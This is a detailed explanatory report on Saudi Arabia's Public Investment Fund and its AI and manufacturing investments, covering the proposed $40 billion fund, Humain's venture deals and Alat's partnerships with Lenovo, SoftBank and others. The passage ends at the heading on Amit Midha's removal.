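# The Saudi Public Investment Fund's AI investment plans, from the proposed $40 billion fund and Project Transcendence to Humain

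## What the Public Investment Fund is and why it turned to AI

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund. In 2024 it had three plans to invest in artificial intelligence and related industries, but it announced only the first itself. In February it launched Alat, a manufacturing company with a stated plan to invest $100 billion by 2030. In March the press reported that PIF was preparing an AI fund of about $40 billion, possibly with the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November Bloomberg reported on Project Transcendence, a planned state AI company with backing of up to $100 billion. In May 2025 PIF launched an AI company under another name, Humain.

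### Who runs the fund and where its money comes from

A royal decree set up PIF inside the Ministry of Finance in 1971. For four decades it was a fairly passive holder of Saudi assets. That changed in 2015, when Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan took it over. It had $150 billion at the time, according to a 2026 analysis of the fund's new strategy by the law firm Steptoe. Oversight moved from the ministry to a cabinet council that the crown prince chairs, and a 2019 law gave the fund more autonomy.

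The crown prince also chairs PIF's board. PIF's annual report for 2025 (PIF, 2026) lists the ministers of finance, economy, commerce and tourism among the other members, along with Al-Rumayyan, the fund's governor and chairman of Aramco, the state-controlled oil company. A board committee handles large investments, new companies and transfers of state assets, and the crown prince receives a report on deals and cash every two weeks. The fund is closely tied to the government, and the finance minister, who has to cover the state's deficit, also helps oversee a fund that seeks money from the state.

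PIF entered 2024 with 2,871 billion riyals under management, or $766 billion at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar. It ended 2024 with $916 billion and 2025 with $906 billion. Most of the 2024 increase was in its holdings of established Saudi companies, probably because it received more Aramco shares. Fortune (2024) reported that a transfer in March 2024 raised the share of Aramco held by PIF and its companies from 8% to 16%, a stake worth $327 billion. The fund's growth in the year of its AI plans therefore seems to have been largely in oil shares, which it cannot spend without selling or borrowing against them.

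Arab News' *PIF assets rise 5% to $1.21tn, net profit more than doubles* (2026) gives a larger figure, $1.21 trillion, from PIF's consolidated accounts, which include everything owned by the companies PIF controls. Some of those companies are banks, so the accounts include 734 billion riyals ($196 billion) of customers' deposits. The $900 billion figure is therefore a better guide to what PIF itself manages.

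PIF gets its money from cash and assets the government transfers to it, loans and bonds, and the earnings it keeps from its investments. The Aramco shares that the state transferred add to the fund's assets and pay it dividends. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, stresses that PIF can reinvest this income outside oil. But the treasury loses the dividends that PIF gains, so AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, called the transfer "a zero-sum game." The institute also estimated that PIF needed another $9 billion to $20 billion in 2024, after counting its dividends and the bonds it had already sold. PIF could fill the gap with more state assets, more debt, its cash reserves or sales of investments. In a later analysis, the institute, now called AGSI, cited estimates that put PIF's capital needs through 2030 at $270 billion.

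PIF does much of its work by founding companies, and now has more than 220 companies in its portfolio. The board approves a new company, PIF supplies capital and proposes people to represent it there, and the company then hires, borrows and buys in its own name. For example, PIF set up Savvy Games Group in 2021, and Savvy later bought the American games publisher Scopely for $4.9 billion. AviLease, PIF's aircraft-leasing company, raised about $850 million in 2025 from its first international bonds. Alat and Humain are also companies of this type. An investment figure announced for such a company can therefore combine PIF's capital, the company's own borrowing and outside partners' money, and nobody has to disclose the proportions at launch.

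### Why AI

At a PIF-sponsored investment forum in Miami on 22 February 2024, Al-Rumayyan said Saudi Arabia was "fairly well positioned to be an AI hub outside of the US", according to Business Recorder's *Saudi sovereign wealth fund pitches kingdom as AI hub* (2024). He gave three reasons: energy, political will and money. AI runs in data centres whose thousands of chips use a great deal of electricity, and he described Saudi Arabia as a global leader in both fossil fuels and renewables. "Nobody talks about energy," he complained, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia set to be global leader in ‘positive’ use of AI* (2024).

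He said PIF was deploying $40 billion to $50 billion a year and would raise that to $70 billion between 2025 and 2030. More than 70% of the fund was going into Saudi Arabia, which helps to explain why he talked of a hub and not only of buying shares in American AI companies. Data centres on Saudi soil would count as investment at home, where most of the money had to go anyway. The speech was a sales pitch, and he left out what the kingdom lacked, above all a chip industry of its own.

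The pitch grew out of Vision 2030, the government's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil, in which PIF is the main investor. For 2021 to 2025, the programme gave the fund four objectives: to grow its assets, open up new sectors, form economic partnerships and bring advanced technology into the country. AI suits all four, but so would many other investments, and objectives this broad do little to distinguish a good AI investment from a bad one. By September 2026 the official language had gone further. *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia’s global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure* (2026), a state news agency report carried by Arab News, described technology as a "national industry" and 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

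PIF also had old ties to Silicon Valley. TIME traces them to 2016, when the fund invested $3.5 billion in Uber, and to the 2017 launch of the desert development Neom, which drew in Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 damaged the relationship, but people later returned because of the cost of AI. Altman reportedly met PIF in late 2023 to seek money for a chip venture, and in March 2024 Amazon pledged more than $5.3 billion for data centres in the kingdom.

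Another reason was rivalry with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which competes with Saudi Arabia for influence and foreign partners. Steptoe argues that the Saudis are at a disadvantage because the kingdom, with almost 38 million people, has to put much of its capital into firms that will employ its citizens, while the UAE is free to spend on building relationships abroad. Steptoe was writing about investment in general, but the need for jobs also makes AI an awkward fit, because data centres cost a lot and employ few people. Saudi officials reportedly wanted a company on the scale of G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi.

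### How the money tightened

Steptoe notes that the Saudi state has run a deficit in nearly every year of the past decade because oil prices stayed low, apart from a brief spike in 2022. PIF's largest building projects, which it calls giga-projects, are still years from profit. Their value on PIF's books fell from 241 billion riyals at the end of 2023 to 211 billion a year later.

A review of spending followed. In September 2025 the crown prince told the Shura Council, an advisory assembly, that he was ready to "cancel or radically change" Vision 2030 targets. Al-Rumayyan began to sort projects into "must-haves" and "good-to-haves", which would wait. Neom was affected most. In January 2026 the government dropped plans to hold the 2029 Asian Winter Games at Trojena, Neom's mountain resort, and in March Italian and Malaysian builders confirmed that PIF had cancelled contracts there worth billions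 of dollars. Work has almost stopped on The Line, Neom's linear city, which Al-Rumayyan classed as a good-to-have. He classed Oxagon, Neom's industrial port, as a must-have. In April PIF also sold 70% of the football club Al-Hilal.

The Iran war, which began in late February 2026, made all this worse by halting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and damaging Saudi petrochemical plants. Al-Rumayyan has said that the fund was reassessing its priorities before the war, and the dates support his account.

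The Saudi government expects to close 2026 with a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). That is more than it had budgeted, and AGSI's *Saudi Fiscal Deficit To Be Larger Than Budgeted in 2026* attributes the overrun to extra spending to support the economy. The government plans a smaller deficit of $50.8 billion for 2027, although MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports a 31% rise in financing costs. These deficits affect PIF directly because two of its four sources of money, cash and assets from the government, depend on how much the state can spare.

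How far PIF has pulled back is open to dispute. Oxford Economics looked at the write-down of the giga-projects and the larger Aramco stake and rejected the idea that the fund was retreating from diversification. The cancelled contracts were for Neom, not AI, which is consistent with that view because a fund with less cash can drop a ski resort to keep paying for something else.

### The 2025 accounts and the new strategy

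PIF lost $12 billion in 2025, after including a $29 billion loss that accounting rules keep outside net profit. Net profit more than doubled to $17 billion, and revenue rose 9% to $120 billion. Both figures are consolidated, so they include the profits and sales of the companies PIF controls. The fund's average annual return since 2017 was 5.8% at the end of 2025, but PIF was still advertising more than 7% in April 2026.

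PIF's cash flow is a better guide than its profit to how it might pay for AI. In 2025, the group's operations generated about $20 billion in cash, and it invested three times as much, $60 billion. Borrowing and new capital supplied $53 billion, and the group's loans grew by 27% to roughly $193 billion.

PIF (2026) announced on 15 April that its board had approved a plan for 2026 to 2030, which it described as a move from "rapid growth and acceleration" to "sustained value creation". The plan divides the fund into three portfolios. The Vision Portfolio develops the Saudi economy, the Strategic Portfolio manages large existing companies and makes selected investments abroad, and the Financial Portfolio invests to earn returns.

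AI has a modest place in the plan. In the public version of the strategy, which came out in August, PIF (2026) splits the Vision Portfolio into six groups of industries, none of which is AI. Humain and Alat appear together under "Advanced Manufacturing & Innovation", which lists "AI capabilities" alongside vehicles, biological medicines and aerospace parts. Neom's entry also mentions AI facilities, along with ports and hydrogen. The Strategic Portfolio can invest in "disruptive technologies" abroad, and PIF's press release on the annual report names AI as one of the themes for such investments. Elsewhere, the strategy treats AI only as a means for PIF to run itself better. At a later forum in Miami, Al-Rumayyan similarly said that "AI is not a race" and called it a tool, not an end product, in remarks that Aramco published.

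The document does not include a figure for AI investment. PIF expects its companies to grow using a mix of its own capital, their retained earnings, and private investment from home and abroad. It will invest early to lower the risk for others, check whether each project can attract outside capital, and move funds elsewhere when priorities change, so being on the list does not guarantee funding for Humain or Alat. PIF may also merge companies whose work overlaps.

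### How to read a headline sum

Many of the figures on this subject are large and round, and how to read them depends largely on who released them. Alat's $100 billion figure came from PIF, so the fund can be held to it. Reports of the $40 billion fund and Project Transcendence came from unnamed people talking to reporters, who may have accurately described real discussions that never led to a decision. Figures also get misreported. TIME, for example, printed Alat's $100 billion as $100 million.

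The Transcendence report's phrase "up to $100 billion" sets a maximum but no minimum, so $5 billion would satisfy it. A deadline also helps to test whether a figure is plausible. For example, to invest $100 billion between early 2024 and 2030, Alat would need to spend around $15 billion a year, about a third of what PIF was then investing annually.

Investment targets, commitments and spending are easily confused. A target is an amount an investor hopes to reach, a commitment is money it has promised to supply when called on, possibly years later, and spending is money already paid out. Al-Rumayyan's $70 billion a year was a target, which implied about $49 billion a year in Saudi Arabia if 70% was invested there. PIF reports that it invested $199 billion in new Saudi projects from 2021 to 2025, or just under $40 billion a year. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is weaker than a commitment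 because it is a statement of intent that is usually not binding. At a PIF forum in February 2025, companies signed more than 140 "MoUs and agreements" worth over $4 billion, a total that combines MoUs with firmer deals.

Finally, the money may not be PIF's. In September 2025 the fund backed a $55 billion buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts, but lenders put up at least $18 billion of that. DataVolt, a data centre developer, signed an agreement with Neom for an "AI factory" campus, with an initial investment of 18.7 billion riyals ($5 billion). In its annual report, PIF lists the agreement among Neom's milestones for the year but doesn't say how DataVolt and Neom will split the cost or how much either has paid.

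## The proposed $40 billion AI fund and the venture investing that followed

All public information about the $40 billion fund comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times first reported the plans on 19 March 2024, citing three people briefed on them. PIF's representatives had discussed a partnership with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and other financiers in the preceding weeks, according to a Reuters summary in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia plans $40bn push into artificial intelligence, NYT reports* (2024). Wall Street banks were helping. The fund was to start in the second half of 2024 and back many kinds of AI business, including chip makers and large data centres. a16z had also talked with PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, about opening an office in Riyadh.

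Three other outlets cited people who described the talks. CNBC's report is still available in a repost by Newsio, *Saudi Arabia reportedly in talks with VC firms like Andreessen Horowitz*. In November 2024, *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*, by Bloomberg's Nair, Martin and Ludlow, repeated what people had told Bloomberg in March. The Information, a technology news site, based its account of the fund on one source.

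| Outlet | Sources | Size | State of the talks | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, via Arab News | Three people | About $40 billion | Plans could still change | PIF, a16z and other financiers |
| CNBC, via Newsio | Two people | $40 billion | Months of talks, nothing final | PIF and a16z; no others known |
| Bloomberg, via Nair and colleagues | Unnamed people | Commitments that might grow to $40 billion | Early talks | PIF and a16z, with PIF running the fund at first |
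| The Information | One person | Comparable to a $45 billion Saudi stake in an earlier fund | Under consideration | The Saudi government and a16z |

The outlets agree on the two main parties and roughly on the sum, but they describe the $40 billion differently. The Times described a fund of about that size, while Bloomberg's sources gave it as the most that commitments might reach, so the fund could have opened with far less. The difference over timing is easier to explain, since PIF and a16z could have talked for months before other financiers joined. CNBC's sources knew of no other financiers, perhaps because they saw less of the talks than the Times' sources did. The four reports can't be counted as independent confirmations, because the same few people may have spoken to several reporters.

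The proposed $40 billion was a large sum for both parties. The joint fund would have been bigger than a16z itself, which managed $35 billion in total at the time. PIF kept most of its money at home and had at most $15 billion a year to invest abroad. If it had supplied the whole $40 billion over four years and spent it on foreign startups, the fund would have used $10 billion of that $15 billion each year.

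### Who would have run it

In a venture fund, outside investors, called limited partners, normally commit the money, and a manager, called the general partner, chooses the startups, often sits on their boards and eventually sells the stakes. The manager typically charges about 2% of the committed money each year and keeps about 20% of the profits. A 2% fee on $40 billion would be $800 million a year. Investors that large usually negotiate a lower rate, but even 1% would be $400 million.

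Bloomberg reported that PIF aimed to run the fund itself at first and to be one of several investors in it. PIF would then have been both manager and limited partner, which leaves a16z's role unclear. The firm might have advised on deals, invested its own money or taken over as manager later. The Times reported that PIF officials were still discussing a16z's role and how the fund would work. None of the accounts gives PIF's share of the $40 billion, how fees would have been split or who would have made the final investment decisions.

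The Information's source compared the proposed fund with the $45 billion that Saudi Arabia put into the Vision Fund, a technology fund of nearly $100 billion that the Japanese company SoftBank raised in 2017. The two commitments were similar in size, but SoftBank managed the Vision Fund and chose its investments. The Information reported that by 2024 the Saudis wanted to be much closer to startups than when they had paid venture capitalists to invest for them. They were also urging the startups they backed to open offices in the kingdom or do business with Saudi companies, which PIF could press for more easily in a fund it ran itself.

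### Old ties and the argument over Saudi money

PIF had already invested in a16z's funds through Sanabil, its venture arm. In spring 2023 Sanabil published a list of its investments, which included 18 startups and almost 40 venture and growth funds (Gordon, 2023, *Saudi Arabia reveals investments in VC firms like Andreessen Horowitz*). The list included a16z, General Atlantic and 500 Global, but did not give the size of any stake. The week before, a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had both spoken at a Miami conference organised by a non-profit that PIF founded. Horowitz was also reportedly a friend of Al-Rumayyan. The 2024 talks were therefore between people who already knew each other, and a deal would have made PIF a16z's partner rather than an ordinary investor in its funds.

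The list was awkward for the American firms because Saudi agents had murdered Khashoggi. US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation, which he denies. After the killing, many technology companies played down their Saudi investors or avoided them, and Altman suspended his role on Neom's board.

Critics of taking PIF's money argue that it buys respectability for a government that has not earned it. Human rights groups made this argument about PIF's purchase of the football club Newcastle United and its backing of the LIV Golf tour, which they called "sportswashing". The same argument applies to a stake in a fashionable AI company, perhaps with more force, since a founder who depends on PIF for the next round of funding has a reason not to criticize that government. Another objection is that a company that takes PIF's money has an investor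 that may invoke the legal privileges of a state. In a US court case over LIV Golf, PIF and Al-Rumayyan claimed sovereign immunity to avoid handing over evidence, but the judge rejected the claim.

The venture firms said little in public to defend taking Saudi money. When The Information asked those on Sanabil's list for comment, they declined or did not reply, except for Village Global, which said it thought "highly of the team". Their main reason was probably financial. High interest rates and a quiet stock market had left many other investors short of cash by 2024, just as AI companies needed more of it. Andreessen had written in June 2023 that failing to pursue global AI dominance aggressively was a considerable threat. Someone who believes that can defend Saudi money as a way to help American companies build faster. But the kingdom hoped to use its investments to develop its own AI,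 so the money might also have helped a competitor.

### What became of the fund

The fund had not launched by the end of 2024, and the talks probably lapsed, although nobody involved has said so on the record. There is also no public record of PIF or a16z announcing the fund or denying the talks, and neither replied to Reuters or CNBC when the story broke. By November 2024, Bloomberg mentioned the talks only in the past tense, in one paragraph at the end of its article on Project Transcendence. Some web articles from 2026 say the fund launched, but they contradict each other on its size and partners.

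a16z later raised a much smaller fund for some of the same things. In August 2026 it announced $1.1 billion for chips, memory, data centres, robotics and other AI hardware, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Andreessen Horowitz Raised a $1.1 Billion Machine Age Fund for AI Hardware* (2026). The firm did not name the investors, so Saudi money may or may not be in it.

The idea resurfaced on the Saudi side at Humain, which launched in May 2025. That month, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told the Financial Times that the company planned a $10 billion venture fund and was discussing joint projects with OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and a16z, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025). The fund, Humain Ventures, was due that summer and would invest in the United States, Europe and Asia. Middle East AI News' *Saudi HUMAIN to create $10 billion venture fund*,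 a newsletter item written with the help of AI, described the talks with a16z as a continuation of PIF's earlier ones. That is plausible, but Semafor reported only that Humain and a16z were talking.

The $10 billion figure was a quarter of the sum in the 2024 reports, but a named executive gave it on the record, which had never happened with the earlier figure. Humain missed its summer 2025 date for launching the fund, and no deal with a16z appears to have followed.

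### The xAI investment

Humain made its largest known venture investment, $3 billion in xAI, without the proposed joint fund. It announced the investment in February 2026, in a press release that Zawya carried. The money was part of a $20 billion funding round, xAI's last before Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it early that month, and Humain's holding then became SpaceX shares. Nair (2026), in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune*, reported that SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion in the largest listing ever, and that its shares rose 19% on the first day. a16z, the other party to the 2024 talks about a joint fund, had also invested in SpaceX and stood to make the biggest return in its history.

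Amin later called the xAI investment "a home run". Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, quoted him and then mentioned PIF's $26 billion stake in SpaceX, which is largely separate from that investment. PIF told US regulators that it held just over 154 million SpaceX shares, worth $26.34 billion, on 30 June, according to Gad (2026), in *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June*. PIF was interested in SpaceX before Humain existed. In 2023 The Information reported that Badeel, a PIF water and electricity company, planned to join a SpaceX funding round.

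By April 2026, PIF owned just under 1% of SpaceX and was discussing buying almost $5 billion more in the company's IPO, partly to keep its stake from shrinking, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (cited in Gad, 2026, *PIF in talks to acquire anchor stake in SpaceX for $5bn*). In June, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) put PIF's order at $1 billion to $5 billion.

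By a rough calculation, little, if any, of PIF's SpaceX stake needs to have come from Humain. Kingdom Holding, another Saudi investor, said that its 42.4 million shares were 0.34% of SpaceX, which implies a total of about 12.5 billion shares. A stake of just under 1% would then be up to 125 million shares, and $5 billion would have bought another 37 million at the listing price of about $135. Together, these would be enough to account for PIF's 154 million shares.

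Bloomberg estimated that Humain's own stake was about 0.24% of SpaceX after the merger, according to The AI Track's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain Invests $3B in Musk’s xAI Before SpaceX Merger*, an article drafted with AI. That would be around 30 million shares, worth about $5 billion at the end of June. It is unclear whether PIF counted them in its filing. If it did, they made up about a fifth of the total.

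On these figures Humain had a paper gain of roughly $2 billion in a few months, a very good return, though smaller than the $26 billion suggests. Some of that gain was soon lost. PIF still held the same 154.1 million shares at the end of September, but their value had dropped to $23.3 billion, according to HoldingsIntel's *Public Investment Fund*, which compiles US filings. SpaceX made up 80% of the American shares PIF reported. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested more widely, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

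### Investment with conditions

Humain will back companies only if they commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to bringing staff to the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen," Amin told Semafor in September 2026. The condition is a firmer version of what the Saudis were asking of startups in 2024. xAI had already met it in November 2025, when it agreed with Humain to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia and to offer its Grok models there.

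The condition brings Humain customers, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they would have chosen Humain's computers freely. A startup that spends part of Humain's investment on Humain's computers is returning that money as revenue. The most sought-after startups can also raise money elsewhere without such terms. Amin says computing in Humain's data centres costs about 30% less than in the rest of the world. If that is right, startups should lose very little by accepting the condition, but Humain should also have little need to impose it.

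Humain's other known investments are in smaller companies. It has a stake in Luma AI, which makes video-generation software. In August 2026 it invested in MOZN, a Riyadh company whose software helps banks detect financial crime. Humain had not backed a Saudi company before, and the deal was among the earliest that Humain Ventures made, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). MOZN will use Humain's online marketplace to sell the products the two companies develop together. The next month Humain invested in Arabic.AI, a translation and document-software company founded in the UAE, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). Humain did not publish the size of either investment. Humain therefore does invest under the name Humain Ventures, although the $10 billion fund does not exist.

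Amin has since told Semafor that Humain would launch a larger venture fund before the end of 2026, possibly exceeding $10 billion, with offices in the United States, Saudi Arabia, France and Britain. A separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, would invest in AI companies inside the kingdom. Humain had not announced a launch by early December 2026.

It is also unclear where the money would come from. Aramco bought 49% of Humain in November and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. That is less than Humain spent on xAI alone, and Humain also has data centres to build. To fill a fund of $10 billion or more, it would probably need new capital from PIF, outside investors or the sale of its SpaceX shares.

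## Alat, the $100 billion manufacturing company

Unlike the $40 billion fund, Alat had public targets and a deadline. The crown prince, who chairs its board, launched it on 1 February 2024 to make Saudi Arabia a global centre for electronics and advanced manufacturing. About a year earlier, PIF had hired Amit Midha, a former Dell executive, to run it. Alat later became the model for Project Transcendence.

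By 2030 Alat was supposed to invest $100 billion, create 39,000 direct jobs and add $9.3 billion to the non-oil economy. Saudi Gazette reported the last two targets at the launch. The planned investment works out to about $2.6 million per direct job, which is a lot for a company making appliances and computers. It makes more sense if much of the money was going into very expensive plants, such as chip factories.

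Alat did not explain where the $100 billion would come from. A Bloomberg interview with Midha, carried by TIME, described it as capital from PIF, but PIF has never published a payment schedule.

When Alat (2024) announced its first partnerships on 20 February, it had seven business units: semiconductors, smart devices, smart buildings, smart appliances, smart health, advanced industrials and next-generation infrastructure. They were to make products in 34 categories. At a conference in Los Angeles in May, Alat (2024) added units for electrification and AI infrastructure, making nine. The AI unit was to make the equipment that surrounds the chips in a data centre, including servers, storage and networking gear. By October 2025, in Arab News' *Alat to begin PC and server production at Riyadh factory this year* (2025), Midha described the unit as a supplier to Humain and DataVolt and asked why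 the kingdom should import products it could make.

Alat offers foreign manufacturers capital and help with setting up in exchange for a factory in Saudi Arabia. In most of its deals, Alat and the manufacturer both fund a joint venture. Twice, Alat has also invested in the manufacturer itself.

### Robots, cameras and air conditioners

Alat and SoftBank, one of its first partners, agreed to invest up to $150 million in an automated plant in Riyadh that would make industrial robots. The first factory was due to open in December 2024. Midha predicted in SoftBank Group's press release that this "initial set-up" would contribute $1 billion to Saudi GDP by 2025. This was always unlikely, since the plant would have had to add more than six times its cost to the economy in about a year.

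The opening date then slipped. When SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, spoke about the venture in Riyadh in October 2024, the factory was still due that December, according to Semafor's *SoftBank’s Son gives a cryptic update on Saudi robot factory* (2024). In February 2025 Midha promised robot exports by the end of May, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to export industrial robots by May* (2025). An undated article by Daleel, a Saudi government site, describes the plant as still under development. It was probably written after the May deadline, because it mentions a stake purchase that Alat completed in August 2025. There is no public report that the plant has opened.

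Alat and Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, agreed to invest $200 million in a joint venture called Alat AIVisio. The venture was to build what Dahua (2024) called its first overseas manufacturing facility. Neither company appears to have reported on the venture's progress since.

The American company Carrier planned a factory and research centre for heating and cooling equipment, which Alat expected to create more than 5,000 jobs, about an eighth of its 2030 jobs target. Carrier said the partners would break ground in 2024, but there is no sign that they did, and they never published the cost. The agreement with the other February partner, the Saudi traffic-technology company Tahakom, covered product designs and research but did not include a factory or state a sum.

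### Lenovo

Alat's largest known deal is with Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, and its terms are public because Lenovo's shares trade in Hong Kong. According to Lenovo's *Strategic Collaboration with Alat and Proposed Issuance of Convertible Bonds* (2024), Alat agreed on 28 May 2024 to buy $2 billion of three-year bonds that pay no interest. When they mature, Alat can take its $2 billion back or exchange the bonds for Lenovo shares at HK$10.42 each, which would give it about 10.8% of the company. Alat can also nominate one Lenovo director.

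Lenovo planned to use the money to repay debts and for general corporate purposes, not to build the Saudi factory. A Lenovo subsidiary runs the factory, and Alat provides the premises. The $2 billion loan is therefore better understood as an incentive for Lenovo to come to Saudi Arabia, and it may turn out to be a cheap one. Lending the money without interest for three years costs Alat around $270 million in forgone interest at 4.5%, the rate Lenovo would owe after a default. In exchange, Alat got the right to buy Lenovo shares at 13.5% below their last closing price, but 10% above their average over the previous 30 trading days.

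Lenovo's shares have since risen sharply. In June 2026 the company sold another $2 billion of convertible bonds at an exchange price of HK$36.70, which was 47.5% above the market price, according to The Standard's *Lenovo plans US$2 billion convertible bond sale*. That puts the market price at about HK$24.90. At that price, the shares Alat can claim would be worth roughly $4.8 billion, a paper gain of $2.8 billion, which is much more than Alat is known to have put into any factory. The gain could still disappear, because Alat cannot convert its bonds before mid-2027.

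The factory is behind schedule. Lenovo broke ground by February 2025, when Midha said it would export computers within the year, and in October he still expected production of PCs and servers to start in 2025. Lenovo showed its first Saudi-made laptop at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, at the end of August 2026. The business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *لينوفو" تكشف أول حاسوب محمول مصنع في السعودية* (2026) that large-scale production would begin late that year with a limited number of products.

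The plant covers 200,000 square metres and has four production lines, for laptops, desktops, servers and Motorola phones. Lenovo's Saudi general manager told Hommadi (2026), in *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026*, that it is the company's largest plant outside China and its first anywhere to make all four products. Lenovo's regional president said the plant would start making and exporting phones in December, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تستعد لبدء تصنيع وتصدير هواتف ذكية ديسمبر المقبل* (2026). As of early December 2026, there were no reports that volume production of any product had begun.

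The factory may not create many of the jobs Alat is targeting. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on Alat to power a clean-energy manufacturing boom* (2025) put the factory's planned level of automation at 70% to 80%.

### TK Elevator

In August 2025 the German manufacturer TK Elevator (2025) announced that Alat had completed its purchase of a 15% stake. The two companies also set up a €160 million ($186 million) joint venture to make elevators and escalators in Saudi Arabia. Midha expected production by 2026, but the venture did not break ground in Dammam until June 2026, according to TradeArabia's *TKE Alat breaks ground on Dammam elevator manufacturing plant* (2026).

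The price Alat paid for its 15% stake in TK Elevator is not public. Reuters reported that the Finnish company Kone agreed in April 2026 to buy TK Elevator for €29.4 billion, including €9.2 billion of net debt. That leaves about €20.2 billion for shareholders, so a 15% stake would be worth about €3 billion, or $3.5 billion. This value will change with Kone's share price, because most of the payment is in Kone shares, and it is only weak evidence of what Alat paid a year earlier. The takeover will close in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *KONE Corporation to Combine With TKE* (2026), and Kone would then own Alat's partner in the Dammam plant.

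### How much of the $100 billion is visible

| Partner | Product | Announced sum | First target date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Industrial robots | Up to $150 million, shared | Opening in December 2024 | No report of an opening |
| Dahua | Surveillance equipment | $200 million, shared | None published | No public update |
| Carrier | Heating and cooling equipment | Not published | Groundbreaking in 2024 | No report of a groundbreaking |
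| Lenovo | Computers, servers and phones | $2 billion in bonds; factory cost not published | Production in 2025 | First laptop shown; volume production due |
| TK Elevator | Elevators and escalators | $186 million joint venture; price of stake not published | Production by 2026 | Plant under construction |

The published sums come to about $2.5 billion, or 2.5% of the target. Only $536 million of that is for factories in Saudi Arabia, and Alat's partners are paying part of it. Counting the TK Elevator stake at Kone's price would raise the total to about $6 billion.

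The total leaves out Carrier, the premises Alat is providing for Lenovo and any investment Alat has not announced. It also leaves out Alat's investment, of an unknown amount, in the automation company Sapphire. Sapphire leased a site in a Riyadh free zone for a plant of 40,000 square feet, according to a press release on Zawya. (Arab News gave the size as 40,000 square metres, which is almost eleven times as large.) A plant of 40,000 square feet is unlikely to have cost billions.

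Even if Alat has invested $6 billion so far, twice as much as is visible, it would still need to invest more than $23 billion a year to reach $100 billion by the end of 2030. That is well over half of what PIF was recently investing each year in all its new Saudi projects.

### Chinese partners and American chip policy

Chip factories could have used up money on this scale, since one typically costs tens of billions of dollars. But the kingdom needed American goodwill to build a chip industry, and Alat had chosen Chinese partners. Bloomberg reported that American officials told the Saudis they would have to choose between Chinese and American technology. The officials feared that China could go through Gulf countries to obtain technology that its companies are not allowed to buy from the United States.

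Dahua was an especially awkward partner. The United States restricts the company's access to American technology, bars imports of its equipment and has linked it to the abuse of Uyghur Muslims in China, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi tech giant expands investments into China, AI*.

Midha told Bloomberg in Los Angeles in May 2024 that Washington had so far asked Alat only to keep its Chinese and American supply chains completely separate. If the Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States, he said, "we will divest". He called the United States Alat's "number one partner" and promised partnerships with two unnamed American technology companies by the end of June.

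The offer had a precedent in Abu Dhabi's G42, which had agreed to give up Chinese technology in return for continued access to American systems. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. Alat would have given up comparatively little by leaving the Dahua venture, because the whole project was worth $200 million. It is not publicly known whether Washington ever asked Alat to leave or whether Alat is still in the venture.

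Later the same month, Alat signed the Lenovo deal, which made it ten times as exposed to a Chinese company. This does not necessarily contradict what Midha had said. The deal depended on clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, and Alat could not waive that condition. Since the investment went ahead, the committee presumably approved it. American officials seem to have objected to particular companies and uses of technology more than to Chinese partners in general. A PC factory is also much less sensitive than a chip plant.

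### How the chip plan failed

At the launch, Midha said that Alat would make a semiconductor investment in 2024 and was already talking to possible partners, but it made none that year. In August 2025, Arab News still called semiconductors a key focus for the company. In April 2026, *Saudi's $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* (Martin, 2026) reported that Alat had dropped its plans to invest in chip production, citing people familiar with the matter.

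Alat had tried several times to invest in chipmakers and get them to build plants in the kingdom, these people said, but lost out to other countries. After the pandemic showed how heavily the world relied on factories in Taiwan, governments in Asia, Europe and the United States had rushed to build their own. Chip plants often need large subsidies, which became harder for Saudi Arabia to offer as oil prices fell and it reviewed its spending. The sources did not name the chipmakers or say what Alat had offered them.

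Competition is a believable but probably incomplete explanation. A company that really had $100 billion to invest could have outbid most governments for at least one plant, so either much of the money was not available or chipmakers had reasons to stay away that a subsidy could not fix. A shortage of skilled workers may have been one of those reasons. Experts consulted by Arab News in 2025 warned that industries like this need specialised workers, advanced infrastructure and years of research. In 2024 the kingdom had also started a cheaper scheme to attract chip-design companies, which do not need their own factories.

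### The removal of Amit Midha

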